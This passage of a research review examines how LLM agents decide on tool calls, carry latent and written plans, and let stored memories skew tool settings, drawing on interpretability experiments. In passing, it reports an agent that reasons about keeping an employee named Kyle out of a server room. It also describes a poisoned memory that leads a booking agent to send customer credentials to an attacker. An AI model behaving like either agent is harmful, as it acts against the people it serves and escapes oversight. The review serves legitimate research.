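Inside the network, analysis verbs suppress an existing tendency to call a tool, while action verbs mostly leave it unchanged. Gong and colleagues found this by using transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders, to split the MLPs' outputs into features. Many of the strongest features became active on analysis prompts and pushed against μ. Removing the contributions of five of these, out of 655,360 features in total, raised the call rate on analysis prompts from 3.0% to 25.5%. Removing random features from the same layers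 gave a rate of 2.5%.

For these prompts, the two kinds of explanation complement each other, since the template explains why the model was inclined to call a tool and the suppressing features explain how one word stopped it. A developer who wants fewer calls could edit either the template or the features. The coding experiments come close to passing the origin test because they trace the internal state to particular words in the context. The telecom experiments do not, because they do not identify what in each conversation had set the state before the intervention.

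### Calling too often

Customer-service agents can act before they have the details they need. *To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied this tendency in six models using When2Call, a benchmark that includes requests where the model should not call a tool. In one case, a user asks for something on Spotify without naming the song or the device, and the model calls the tool anyway. Qwen3.5-9B was right on 96.5% of the cases that needed a call but only 37.6% of those that didn't.

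Shi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features that are more active before calls and others that are more active before requests for information. They let m be the average activation of the first group minus that of the second, and fitted

P(call) = σ(βm + β₀)

where σ converts any number into a probability and σ(0) = 0.5. If the balance of features were all that mattered, β₀ would be zero and the model would call half the time at m = 0. For Qwen3.5-4B, the fitted probability at that point was 0.894. It reached 0.5 only at m = −β₀/β = −0.533, where the features against calling were clearly stronger. All six models showed an offset in this direction.

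The size of the offset depends on how the researchers measure the balance, because two groups of features can have equal average activation without providing equal evidence. The sign is fairly robust, since it held in 34 of 36 settings when Shi and colleagues retrained the autoencoders or varied their design. Their claim that the bias is intrinsic to the model is harder to establish, because a term that stays constant across a benchmark could come from wording that its prompts share. The format template in Gong and colleagues' experiments has this kind of effect.

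To correct the bias, Shi and colleagues added a vector designed to shift m by −β₀/β. On Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy rose from 37.6% to 54.6% where no call was needed and fell from 96.5% to 91.7% where a call was needed. Overall accuracy rose by 5.1 points. The correction did not help on the two Gemma models, whose features barely separated justified calls from unjustified ones.

Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to ask when details were missing, raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on no-call cases much further, to 79.4%, but cut its accuracy on necessary calls to 67.7%. On a second benchmark, with 100 examples, this model's overall accuracy was 91% with the sentence and 80% with the vector. For Ministral-3-8B, the sentence reduced accuracy from 85% to 69%, while the vector left it at 85%. In these tests, editing the context had stronger but less predictable effects than the vector.

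A correction can also replace one mistake with another, because a model that shouldn't call a tool may have to choose between asking a question, answering directly and declining. Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, tracked these outcomes separately. They steered Qwen3-8B in 87 cases where it should have declined but called a tool. Steering stopped the call in 52 cases. The model declined in 38 of these and made a different mistake in the other 14. None of 59 random directions did as well.

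An intervention can produce a net gain and still break many decisions that were already right. On Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, one intervention produced a net gain of 55 correct decisions but broke 52 of the 93 correct decisions it touched. Li and Li apply their steering vectors only when a probe detects a likely error. They found that the probe's accuracy stayed high in layers where steering had become much less effective, so the best layer for detecting an error may not be the best one for correcting it.

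### Choosing among tools

After the refund agent opens a call, it still has to name a tool, and confusing `cancel_reservation` with `get_reservation_details` could be a serious mistake. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over two or three example requests for each tool. To steer the model from one tool to another, they added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to its activations just before it wrote its answer.

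With 15 invented tools, steering switched the call to the chosen target in 56–78% of pairs across eight models. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs. The rate with steering was 47–77% on real tools from the τ-bench airline agent, but only 23–37% on ToolBench, a collection of real programming interfaces. On ToolBench, the steered models usually chose the right domain, such as finance, but the wrong tool within it. This happens because the tool names in each domain begin with the same token, and steering at the last layer affects only the first token of the answer. For the same reason, steering never turned `get_weather` into `get_news`.

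The vector may therefore only promote a word. Wu and colleagues tested this in three models by removing the part of the vector that directly raises the scores of tool names. Steering then failed almost completely at the last layer. In the middle layers, where steering had beaten a direct boost to the target's name by the most, 92–100% of the successful switches still occurred. This suggests that part of the choice takes shape earlier in the network.

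A model's choice of tool can be read from its activations, but it is harder to know what the reading means. A separate program given only the user's request predicted the correct tool about as well as the activations did, so an accurate reading may reflect little more than the topic. In 20 airline tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the model's choice of tool with the one they read from its activations. Across five models, the change in success rate ranged from −30 to +5 points. They did not test steering inside an agent's loop.

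Activations may still be useful for warning of wrong tool calls. Calls were more likely to be wrong when the activations were about equally close to the averages for two tools, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.78 in four models. Each AUROC is based on only 13 to 61 errors.

### What training for tool use changes

The twin refund agents had the same weights and different contexts. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) instead compares two models with different weights on the same prompts. The models are Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it trained to call tools through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. On 100 prompts, the trained model named an available tool 19% of the time, while the original never did. The change in weights explains this difference, because the contexts were the same.

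To find what had changed, they used a crosscoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns features from two models at once. Their version reserves some features for each model. Amplifying one feature reserved for the trained model raised its score by 65 points on 40 prompts (95% confidence interval: 48 to 82 points).

The scoring is lenient, however, because it counts any call that names a tool listed in the prompt. In one example from Shportko and colleagues, the model asks the user for more details before steering. After steering, it invents a user who wants to split a list of numbers into chunks of two and calls a tool to do so, which the scoring counts as an improvement. The feature responds mostly to formatting markers, so steering may have strengthened the model's habit of producing tool calls more than its ability to use tools well.

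The crosscoder also did not isolate everything that training had changed. Passing the original model's activations through a crosscoder, without steering, raised that model's score from 0% to 6.8% on average. Amplifying the feature does not establish whether the trained model needs it to call tools.

### Warnings before an action

An airline might want to know whether an agent is about to skip a necessary lookup or do something risky. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on sparse-autoencoder features from just before each step of multi-step runs. One probe predicted whether the step required a tool, with an accuracy of 75.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Another classified the coming tool call as low, medium or high risk, with an accuracy of 90.3% for GPT-OSS and 88.5% for Gemma.

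The second pair of figures is less impressive than it looks because most calls in the data were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have scored 88.8% and 86.7%. The probe is useful for finding the rare high-risk calls. For GPT-OSS, it identified 49 of the 69.

The probe for tool need may be more useful. When Tatsat and Shater replayed runs with GPT-OSS, the model missed 34.2% of the calls it should have made, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. They also removed the features that mattered most to the probe, but they reran only the probe, so they did not test whether the model uses those features. Probes on the raw activations were more accurate on this kind of data. Tatsat and Shater prefer the sparse features because people can inspect them, but several of the top features for tool need had labels such as "numbers and numerical data".

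### Chains of calls

An agent rarely makes only one tool call. The refund agent may look up a customer, use the customer's number to find a booking and use the booking code to cancel a flight. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) tested whether a model's activations contain these links between calls. They ran Qwen3-32B as a shop's customer-service agent in τ-bench and trained a probe on pairs of calls to predict whether the output of the first supplied an argument for the second. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.792 using only the order of the calls and 0.823 using both the order and the tools' names. The activations therefore added some information beyond call order and tool names, but not much.

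They also altered tool results and ran the agent again. Replacing one identifier with another valid one had no detectable effect on the links the probe read, although only about 32 of the 120 replacements affected something a later call would have used. When they emptied a result, the agent adapted its later steps, and the probe's reading changed in 53% of runs.

Patching had much less effect. Sun and Kazakov copied activations at the earlier call between runs that differed in one link. This slightly shifted a probe's output at the later call, which is evidence that the information travels through the network. But the agent's next call never changed in either Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.3-70B. Although probes can read the links, nobody has yet shown that the agent uses this representation to choose its next step.

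Researchers therefore still lack a tested internal explanation for much of an agent's tool use, including how it recovers from a failed call and how a stored memory changes a tool's settings. Patching between the refundable and non-refundable booking records would test one such case, if researchers let the run continue until the agent had either paid the customer or refused to.

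## Planning: plans inside the network and plans written down

Language model researchers use "planning" to mean two things. Partway through a sentence, a model may already represent a word it will reach later, and this representation may influence the words in between. Researchers call this latent planning, because the plan exists only in the activations. An agent may also write a plan as text, such as "look up the booking, check the fare rules, then decide on the refund", and read it again on every later call. An experimenter can edit or delete a written plan without modifying the network.

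### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Rhyming verse is a convenient place to look for latent plans because the end of a line has to rhyme with the line before. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave their model Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the middle of the line as well as its end. They also planted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and 70% of the new lines ended with the planted word. However, they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined.

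Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for latent planning. In forward planning, a representation causes the model to produce a particular word or concept some way beyond the next token. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept. A model completing "The capital of Texas" may show only forward planning. It may represent "Austin" from the start, and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin". But the next word is "is" whatever the capital, so the representation need not have affected the words before the answer.

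Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, using transcoders to split activations into features. The simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if it is going to say "accountant" next. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Removing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, and boosting them fivefold made it more likely. The effect mostly disappeared when they froze the model's other features, so the "accountant" features work partly through later features that choose the article.

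Couplets gave a weaker result. The 14-billion-weight model rhymed about 60% of the time but showed little sign of a plan when it started the second line. Near the end of that line, features marking the approaching line end directed attention back to the first line and brought the rhyme sound forward. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line toward a new rhyme made the larger models produce that rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen cut the last word from both the steered and the original lines, then had the steered model complete them. It produced the new rhyme equally often for both, so the steered lines had not prepared for it any better than the original lines.

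Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, calling implicit planning universal. They also steered models towards a new rhyme and cut off the last word of the second line, but they removed the first line before asking the unsteered model to finish. The model still found the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the wording of the second line must have contained information about that rhyme.

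The disagreement probably comes from differences between the tests. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line and the steering in place, and these may have been enough to produce the rhyme whatever the wording in between. Maar and colleagues' test can detect weaker hints, but it also counts hints from the very end of the line. In one of their examples, steering changed the ending "every trick" to "sun and rain". "Rain" is easy to guess after "sun and", so a model needs to look only a few words ahead to set it up. Hanna and Ameisen also found some of this short-range planning, with features for "night" active before the model wrote "in the night". Both sets of results are compatible with models that prepare a short phrase more often than a whole line.

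### A plan that a probe can read but the model does not use

Steering at the last word of the first line is weaker evidence of planning than steering at the line break. The last word determines the rhyme, so changing its activations is a lot like changing the prompt. At the line break, the activations need to encode the rhyme only if the model is preparing for what comes next.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared the two positions in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion weights. They first trained probes to predict the rhyming word that the model would later write, on average eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probe did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the new line, so by this measure all three models were planning.

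They then patched activations between prompts with different rhymes, such as one ending in "fright" and one ending in "fear", and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. These are the results from patching every layer at one position:

| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
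| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. The other models took the rhyme from the first line's last word while writing, even though a probe could also read it from the line break. From the probes alone, researchers would have concluded that Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had a plan at the line break, where changing the activations has almost no effect.

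In Gemma-3-27B, patching one layer at a time showed a handover from the rhyme word to the line break. Around layer 30, patching the rhyme word stopped changing the rhyme and patching the line break began to change it, with a peak of 63% of lines at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced the handover to five attention heads. When they let the line break receive only the information these heads carried from the rhyme word, 57% of lines switched rhyme, about 90% of the peak. Random sets of heads had no effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the peak is 48% to 78%, but the difference from the other models is far larger than that uncertainty.

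This is one of the clearest cases of locating a plan inside a language model. Maar and colleagues found a similar pattern when they steered models at the line break, with a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads accounted for 59–93% of the effect in four examples. Identifying such heads explains how a particular model carries a rhyme forward, but it doesn't show that models in general have a planning module. The heads that mattered for rhymes in Gemma2 9B also contributed little to answering questions.

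### How far ahead models plan

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) proposed criteria for planning that apply however far ahead the planned token is. A feature counts as part of a plan if it promotes a later token and if suppressing it changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output. Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features promoting "habit" had an effect only at the last word, so Gemma-2-2B had improvised its rhyme, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned one for the same line.

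The same model did plan in some programming problems. In one, it had to sort a list of marks by the second item of each entry, which is item 1 in the code. A feature promoting that "1" was active several tokens before the model wrote it. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket early instead of adding the sorting rule, and the program failed its test. They examined 60 problems that the model could solve and found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, leaving the rest unclassified. The criteria for planning may be slightly too easy to meet in code, because once the model has closed the bracket, it has no place to write the "1", whatever the suppressed feature represented.

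The distance also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar and on finding paths through a network of nodes. They compressed the prompt's activations into a short code and measured how much knowing that code reduces uncertainty about the model's state at later tokens (their mutual information). In the grammar task, mutual information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. It stayed high in the path task, and on short paths the prompt's activations shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first, possibly because the model was working backwards from the goal. But shared information, like a probe's accuracy, does not establish that the model uses that information.

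Networks trained to play games also represent future moves. Nainani and colleagues cite a chess network that represents good moves up to three half-moves ahead, and a network for the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban that represents the sequence of pushes it needs to make.

These distances are very short compared with the work agents now do, which includes tasks that take skilled people many hours. Such tasks take many calls to the model, with tool results arriving in between, whereas a rhyme eight tokens away falls within a single call. Latent planning became stronger with model size in Qwen3, so the models that do such work may plan further ahead than the ones in these experiments. But nobody has traced a latent plan over anything close to the length of these tasks, and agents on long tasks often write their plans down.

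### Changing the written plan

An agent that writes a plan and then succeeds may not have followed the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that the agent may have reached the goal by memorisation or chance. It also distinguishes whether an agent carries out its plan from whether the plan suited the task.

The largest experiment on this changed a plan that the scaffold supplied. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a scaffold for fixing bugs in software, with four different models. Its standard instructions give four phases: navigate the code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and validate the patch. They scored how closely each run followed the plan as

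compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

where coverage is the share of planned phases that appear, order is the share that first appear in the right sequence, and fidelity falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that only navigates and patches scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity, which gives 0.63.

High compliance was poor evidence that an agent was following instructions. When Liu and colleagues deleted the whole plan, most runs with Devstral-small, a model specialised in coding, still went through the four phases in order, presumably because training had taught it the routine. The two DeepSeek models mostly went straight from navigating to patching, and they solved fewer problems than they had with the plan. As in the earlier twins argument, the instructions explain why a DeepSeek agent behaves differently with the plan than without it, while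 the weights explain why Devstral-small's behaviour depends so little on the plan.

The written plan had some influence even on models that had already learned the routine. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced the bug less consistently when the plan omitted that phase than when they had no plan. Their success rates also fell, and Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than none. That conclusion is less secure for DeepSeek-R1, which in 349 cases began writing tool calls in the wrong format, a failure that has little to do with planning. Models could also depart from the plan, as Devstral-small did when it was told to patch before reproducing the bug but still reproduced it first.

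### How long a written plan keeps its effect

Liu and colleagues could see whether behaviour changed, but not whether the model was still drawing on the plan at a given step. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, looked inside the network for this. They ran Llama-3.1-70B on 80 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and asked it early on to list the actions it would take. They then replayed each run with the same actions and observations but without the request for a plan and the reply. Before each action, they compared the activations h in the two versions:

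contrast = 1 − cos(h with plan, h without plan)

The contrast is 0 when the activations point in the same direction. Averaged over 15 layers, it was 0.453 just before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second.

This doesn't show that the model had forgotten the plan after one action. The replayed history included the thought and action that the model had written while it could still read the plan, so the version without the plan still contained some of its content. The two histories also differed in length, which by itself affects activations. The pattern isn't general either, since in an exploratory test on 15 tasks with Qwen3-32B, which reasons at length before acting, the contrast grew over the run to about 0.13.

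A separate test measured whether agents finished their tasks when the scaffold deleted old messages. With its full history, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded in 56.7% of 150 runs. With only the standing instructions and the four latest messages, it succeeded in 22.0%. Keeping the plan as well did not help (20.7%). The agent seems to have needed the record of what it had seen and done much more than it needed the plan, though Mehta and Datta caution that the conditions also differed in how much text they kept.

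Repeating the plan every five steps raised success rates for the bug-fixing agents, but putting the plan back into the context made almost no difference in 30 household tasks. This may be because a bug-fixing run fills up with code and error messages that can distract the agent from its plan, whereas a household task is short and its next step is often obvious from the last observation.

The reasoning that an agent writes between actions can also contain a plan, and its effect may depend on how researchers edit it. *Thought Branches* (2025) gives examples from an agent that reads a company's email and considers how to keep an employee called Kyle out of a server room. In one, researchers inserted a question about whether an idea was even possible, and the agent carried on with the same plan. In another, resampling a sentence introduced doubt about a theory about Kyle's passcode, and the agent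 switched to writing to the chief executive or the board. Two examples can't establish how often this happens, but they show why one failed edit is weak evidence that the reasoning has no effect, since a model may continue past a sentence that doesn't fit.

### Whether a long plan has a location

Suppose the refund agent decides at step 3 to hand the customer to a human at step 30. The model stores nothing between calls, so the decision is lost if the scaffold deletes all the text that led to it or reflects it.

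A plan could still persist without the agent ever writing it down. In a standard transformer, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the model recomputes the same activations for the opening text on every call, as long as that text stays the same. Something the model worked out while reading the customer's second message would be there again at step 30, and attention heads could retrieve it. In this sense, a long plan could be located at certain layers and certain positions in the context. Alternatively, the agent might work out each step afresh from the record of what it has done.

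In the couplets, Gemma-3-27B carries the rhyme forward to the line break, while Qwen3-32B goes back to the original word. Patching could distinguish the same two possibilities in an agent. This would need two runs whose written plans share their first several steps and then diverge, for example, one ending with a travel certificate and the other with a transfer to a human. At the point of divergence, the researcher would copy activations from one run into the other, first at the plan's tokens and then at later tokens. If the agent's action switches only when the patch covers the plan, the model is still reading the plan. If patching later tokens is enough, the model has carried the decision forward.

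A researcher could test whether an agent can rebuild a plan by letting it read the plan and act on it for a while, then replacing the plan with unrelated text of the same length. Mehta and Datta recommend this type of design, in which two runs see the plan before one of them loses it. If the agent still takes the planned steps, it must be recovering them from its record or from habits learned in training. Comparing these runs with ones that never had the plan would help to separate the two explanations.

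An unwritten plan would be harder to find, because nobody would know which tokens to patch. Hanna and Ameisen suggest starting from a direction in the activations that represents a whole action, such as a refusal, and tracing its causes. To meet their two conditions, a representation at step 3 would have to cause the transfer at step 30 and change some of the steps in between. Such an effect may be hard to detect even if it exists, since Sun and Kazakov's patches never changed even the agent's next tool call.

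## Memory: stored preferences that change an agent's actions

An agent with long-term memory keeps notes about its user and rereads some of them in later sessions. An accurate note can still do harm if the agent applies it to the wrong task. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied cases where stored personal preferences change the settings an agent chooses for tool calls in unrelated work tasks, which they call tool drift. They both changed what agents read and looked inside a model, so the two kinds of explanation can be compared on the same cases.

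### A catalogue merge

In one scenario, Marcus, who manages an online shop's product catalogue, asks an agent to merge a large supplier feed into it a few days before a summer promotion. The merge tool has three critical settings: how thoroughly to validate the data, how hard to look for duplicates, and whether to save a snapshot so that the shop can undo the merge. The agent has also read that Marcus speed-reads novels, times his showers and never backs up his phone photos, none of which is relevant to the merge.

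Dabas and colleagues ran each scenario under three conditions. In the first, the agent knew only the user's name and job. In the second, it also had neutral memories, such as how Marcus takes his coffee. In the third, it had biased memories like the ones about speed-reading and showers. The neutral memories matched the biased ones in length and detail, which controls for the effect of having any memories at all.

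In one pair of runs, the agent without memories chose comprehensive validation, the deepest duplicate check and a snapshot. With the biased memories, it chose quick validation and the middle level of duplicate check, but still saved a snapshot. Two of the three settings got worse, so the degradation rate was 2/3. In general,

r = settings worse than in the matched run without memories / all critical settings

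and tool drift is r with biased memories minus r with neutral ones.

The full benchmark has 105 scenarios, three for each combination of five traits (such as impatience and frugality) and seven professional fields. Averaged over five runs of each scenario, the rate for the eight models ranged from 0.38 (Llama-3.3-70B) to 0.83 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) with biased memories, and from 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The newest of the eight models came out in March 2026, so the figures may not hold for current models.

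These are worst-case rates. A language model wrote the scenarios and revised each one up to three times to increase drift in GPT-5.2, and the benchmark uses the version with the most drift. The results show how far irrelevant memories can move an agent's settings, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

The model that wrote the memories could see the tool's description and reuse its words. In one memory, for instance, Marcus gives each chapter of a novel a "quick scan", and "quick" is one of the validation modes. To remove this overlap, Dabas and colleagues gave each scenario the biased memories from a different scenario about the same trait. These memories shared no words with the request or the settings. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 85% of its drift and GPT-5.4 kept 41%, so shared words account for a small part of the effect in Gemini and a large part in GPT-5.4.

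### Changing the memory system

In the main experiment, the scaffold pasted every memory into the prompt. Many deployed systems do the same, according to *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on when assistants should forget. Other systems store a summary of each conversation and retrieve only the entries that look relevant. Dabas and colleagues tested three such frameworks, Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem, with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simulated user mentioned the preferences in casual conversation, and the framework selected what to keep.

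The drift persisted in all three frameworks. Dabas and colleagues report that the frameworks often dropped the personal context, so that a habit at mealtimes became a general instruction to be quick. Losing the context could plausibly turn a harmless remark into a harmful memory, but drift also occurred when the context was kept. With the full memories in the prompt, GPT-5.4's degradation rate was 0.50, compared with 0.35 to 0.41 in the frameworks, and Gemini's was 0.80, compared with 0.71 to 0.73. The frameworks may have failed to store or retrieve some of the preferences, which would hide any extra harm from losing the context.

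The conversations were also unusual because the model playing the user knew which setting it was supposed to affect and had instructions to make the preference survive summarising. In the sample conversation, the user ends by asking for just the immediate answer to casual questions. A framework that stores this as a general preference loses the important restriction to casual questions, but the user did ask for something similar.

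Drift also depends on the tool's design. Dabas and colleagues used a language model to scan 6,062 publicly listed tools for settings that a personality trait might influence, and it flagged 608. They then took 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools and tried to write scenarios that would cause drift in GPT-5.2. They succeeded with 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, the agent made a software project public instead of private, even though the project contained code covered by health-privacy law.

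### Inside Llama-3.3-70B

Dabas and colleagues examined the internals of only one model, Llama-3.3-70B. They wrote the tool call up to the point where the model had to fill in a critical setting, so the next token determined whether the setting got worse. This makes the behaviour about as easy to study as the decision to call a tool.

First they found a direction in the activations for each trait. They told the model explicitly to show the trait in its tool calls, then told it to show the opposite, and took the difference between the average activations, v. They then measured how far a set of memories moved the activations along that direction, with no such instructions in the prompt:

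shift = (h with memories − h without memories) · v / |v|

For all five traits, the shift was larger with biased memories than with neutral ones, and the gap grew through the middle and later layers. So reading that Marcus rushes his showers affects the model somewhat like an instruction to rush. Dabas and colleagues describe the memories as implicit steering vectors.

To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they steered against v in 66 scenarios where biased memories had made Llama choose a worse setting. This restored the correct value in 49 of them (74%). They estimated v for each scenario from the others with the same trait, so v was not fitted to the scenario being tested.

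They conclude that the direction causally controls the altered setting. But, as in other steering experiments, correcting the setting does not establish that the memories had changed it through that direction. Pushing a model towards thoroughness might make it more thorough regardless of what had made it careless. They also report no comparison with random directions of the same size, which the manipulation test requires. A stronger test would restore the activation along v alone, and then everything except that component, as Gong and colleagues did with their tool-call vector.

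The comparison with steering also works better for tendencies than for facts. *TASK Memory* (2026) cites an experiment in which models cleanly used a fact at most 15% of the time when it was stored only as a steering direction, compared with 96–98% when it was in the context. A single direction might capture most of what an agent takes from a note about impatience, but it would probably not be enough for a booking code.

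Dabas and colleagues also measured attention at the token where the model chooses the setting. When the memories were biased, the model attended more to them and less to the request, the tool description and the partly written call. It attended especially strongly to memories that shared words with the setting. Replacing those words with synonyms reduced drift from 0.331 to 0.237, so most of the effect remained without the shared words, as the shift along v would suggest.

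### Which repair each finding suggests

These findings answer different questions about the same tool call:

| Finding | Question it helps to answer | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Biased memories worsen settings far more than neutral ones | Why did this agent choose worse settings than an identical one without the memories? | Keep irrelevant memories out of the context |
| Frameworks drop the personal context | How did a habit come to look like a general instruction? | Store each preference with the situation it applies to |
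| Biased memories shift activations along the direction for explicit instructions | How does the model turn a habit into a setting? | Steer against the direction, or retrain the model |
| Memories that share words with the setting attract more attention | Why did this memory affect this setting? | Reword the settings |

Filtering works well when relevance is obvious. A small model that checked each memory for relevance to the request removed every biased memory in the benchmark. But in 50 harder cases, it kept only 61.0% of the relevant memories and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. In one case, the agent plans meals for a user who follows the philosopher Peter Singer's ethics. The memory is relevant because it implies that the user is vegetarian, which a filter could easily miss. Prompting GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories reduced its degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still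 far above the 0.07 with neutral memories.

If an irrelevant memory and a real instruction move the activations in the same direction, as the main internal finding indicates, steering against that direction will probably weaken the instruction too. Marcus might have a good reason to ask for quick validation, and an agent steered towards thoroughness could ignore him. Training might teach a model to distinguish irrelevant memories from real instructions. Dabas and colleagues suspect that current training rewards personalisation and rarely penalises its misuse, but they did not test this.

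It is also uncertain how much of the internal account applies to other models. Llama-3.3-70B drifted least of the eight and answers without reasoning first, whereas six of the others reasoned before acting, so a memory could influence the setting through their written reasoning. Because each scenario contains only one call to one tool, the findings have not yet passed the trajectory test, and the experiments do not show whether an agent would notice a missing snapshot two steps later and go back to create it.

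### When the store rewrites itself

The memories in these experiments stayed fixed once written. In many agents, the model also edits its memory store after each session, merging and shortening old entries to make room for new ones. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, illustrate the risk with a user who likes "mild spicy food". One rewrite changes this to "likes spicy food", a later one changes it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent eventually recommends ghost pepper wings.

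If each rewrite of the memory store adds an error of at most ε, the total after T rewrites can grow to Tε. Lam and colleagues propose keeping an unalterable log of the original conversations and checking the store against it every N rewrites, which would limit the error to about Nε plus whatever the check fails to correct. This argument is theoretical and assumes that the checks work.

Even a single entry may be hard to check. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) examined 400 entries written by two memory systems. Between 17% and 21% remained unsupported after a search of the earlier conversations. An entry can be wrong even if each part of it is true. For example, a system may record that a user moved to Boston because of a new job, when the user did move and start the job but moved for another reason. The models used as checkers in the study accepted 59–89% of the unsupported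 entries.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how repeatedly rewriting a model's memory affects its performance. They chose 19 puzzles, in the style of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions and updated them after each puzzle. By the tenth round, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen from 100% to 52.6%. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100% even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. The model and the solutions were the same in both cases, so the drop came from how the updates were organised.

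To find out which part of the updating did the damage, they restricted what the model could see or change in a longer series of puzzles:

| What happens at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model may rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| It may only add lessons, but sees the old ones | 50.0% |
| It may add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| It may only add lessons and cannot see the old ones | 70.0% |
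| The agent keeps the original records instead of lessons | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging single step. The table doesn't clearly support this, since banning edits while still showing the model its old lessons recovered only 6.8 of the 33.4 points between the first row and the last. Hiding the old lessons recovered another 20 points. Earlier mistakes seem to do much of their harm by influencing the lessons the model writes next.

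More capable agents had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues let four models manage their own memory through a general-purpose coding agent, and all four improved at first and then got worse. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% without memory to 58%, then fell to 48%, so it still did better with memory than without it.

### Tracing an action to one memory

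When an agent with dozens of memories does something harmful, its operator needs to know which entry to correct. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories. The agent sends the customer's credentials to an attacker's payment address, which is in a memory that looks routine. Another memory looks suspicious and receives a lot of attention, but is harmless.

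Pan and colleagues identify the memory responsible by replaying the run. They restore the agent to its state before the action, have a language model remove any harmful content from one memory, and let the run continue to its end. They do this for each memory in turn and compare the outcome with the original, repeating each test three times because agents behave somewhat randomly. A memory counts as a cause if changing it alters the next action, stops an attack or policy violation, or lets a failed task succeed. This procedure follows the consequences through the rest of the run, which the experiments on tool drift did not do.

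Replaying a run for every memory is too slow for a working agent, so the researchers trained a detector to predict the replay results from what the agent had read before acting. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, the detector's AUROC was about 0.94 on two benchmarks and 0.83 on the hardest. About 4% of the memories in the hardest benchmark were culprits. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the detector found 55% of them, so among 1,000 memories it would catch about 23 culprits and wrongly flag about 96 others.

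Replays can also miss a cause. *MemCredit* (2026) points out that if two memories contain the same necessary fact, removing either one may change nothing. Suppose the refund agent has two notes about the March voucher. Deleting either one alone leaves the refusal in place, although the agent would agree if both were gone. Redundant components cause the same problem for ablation inside a network. *MemCredit* therefore measures a memory's effect relative to a particular set of other memories, and varies that set.

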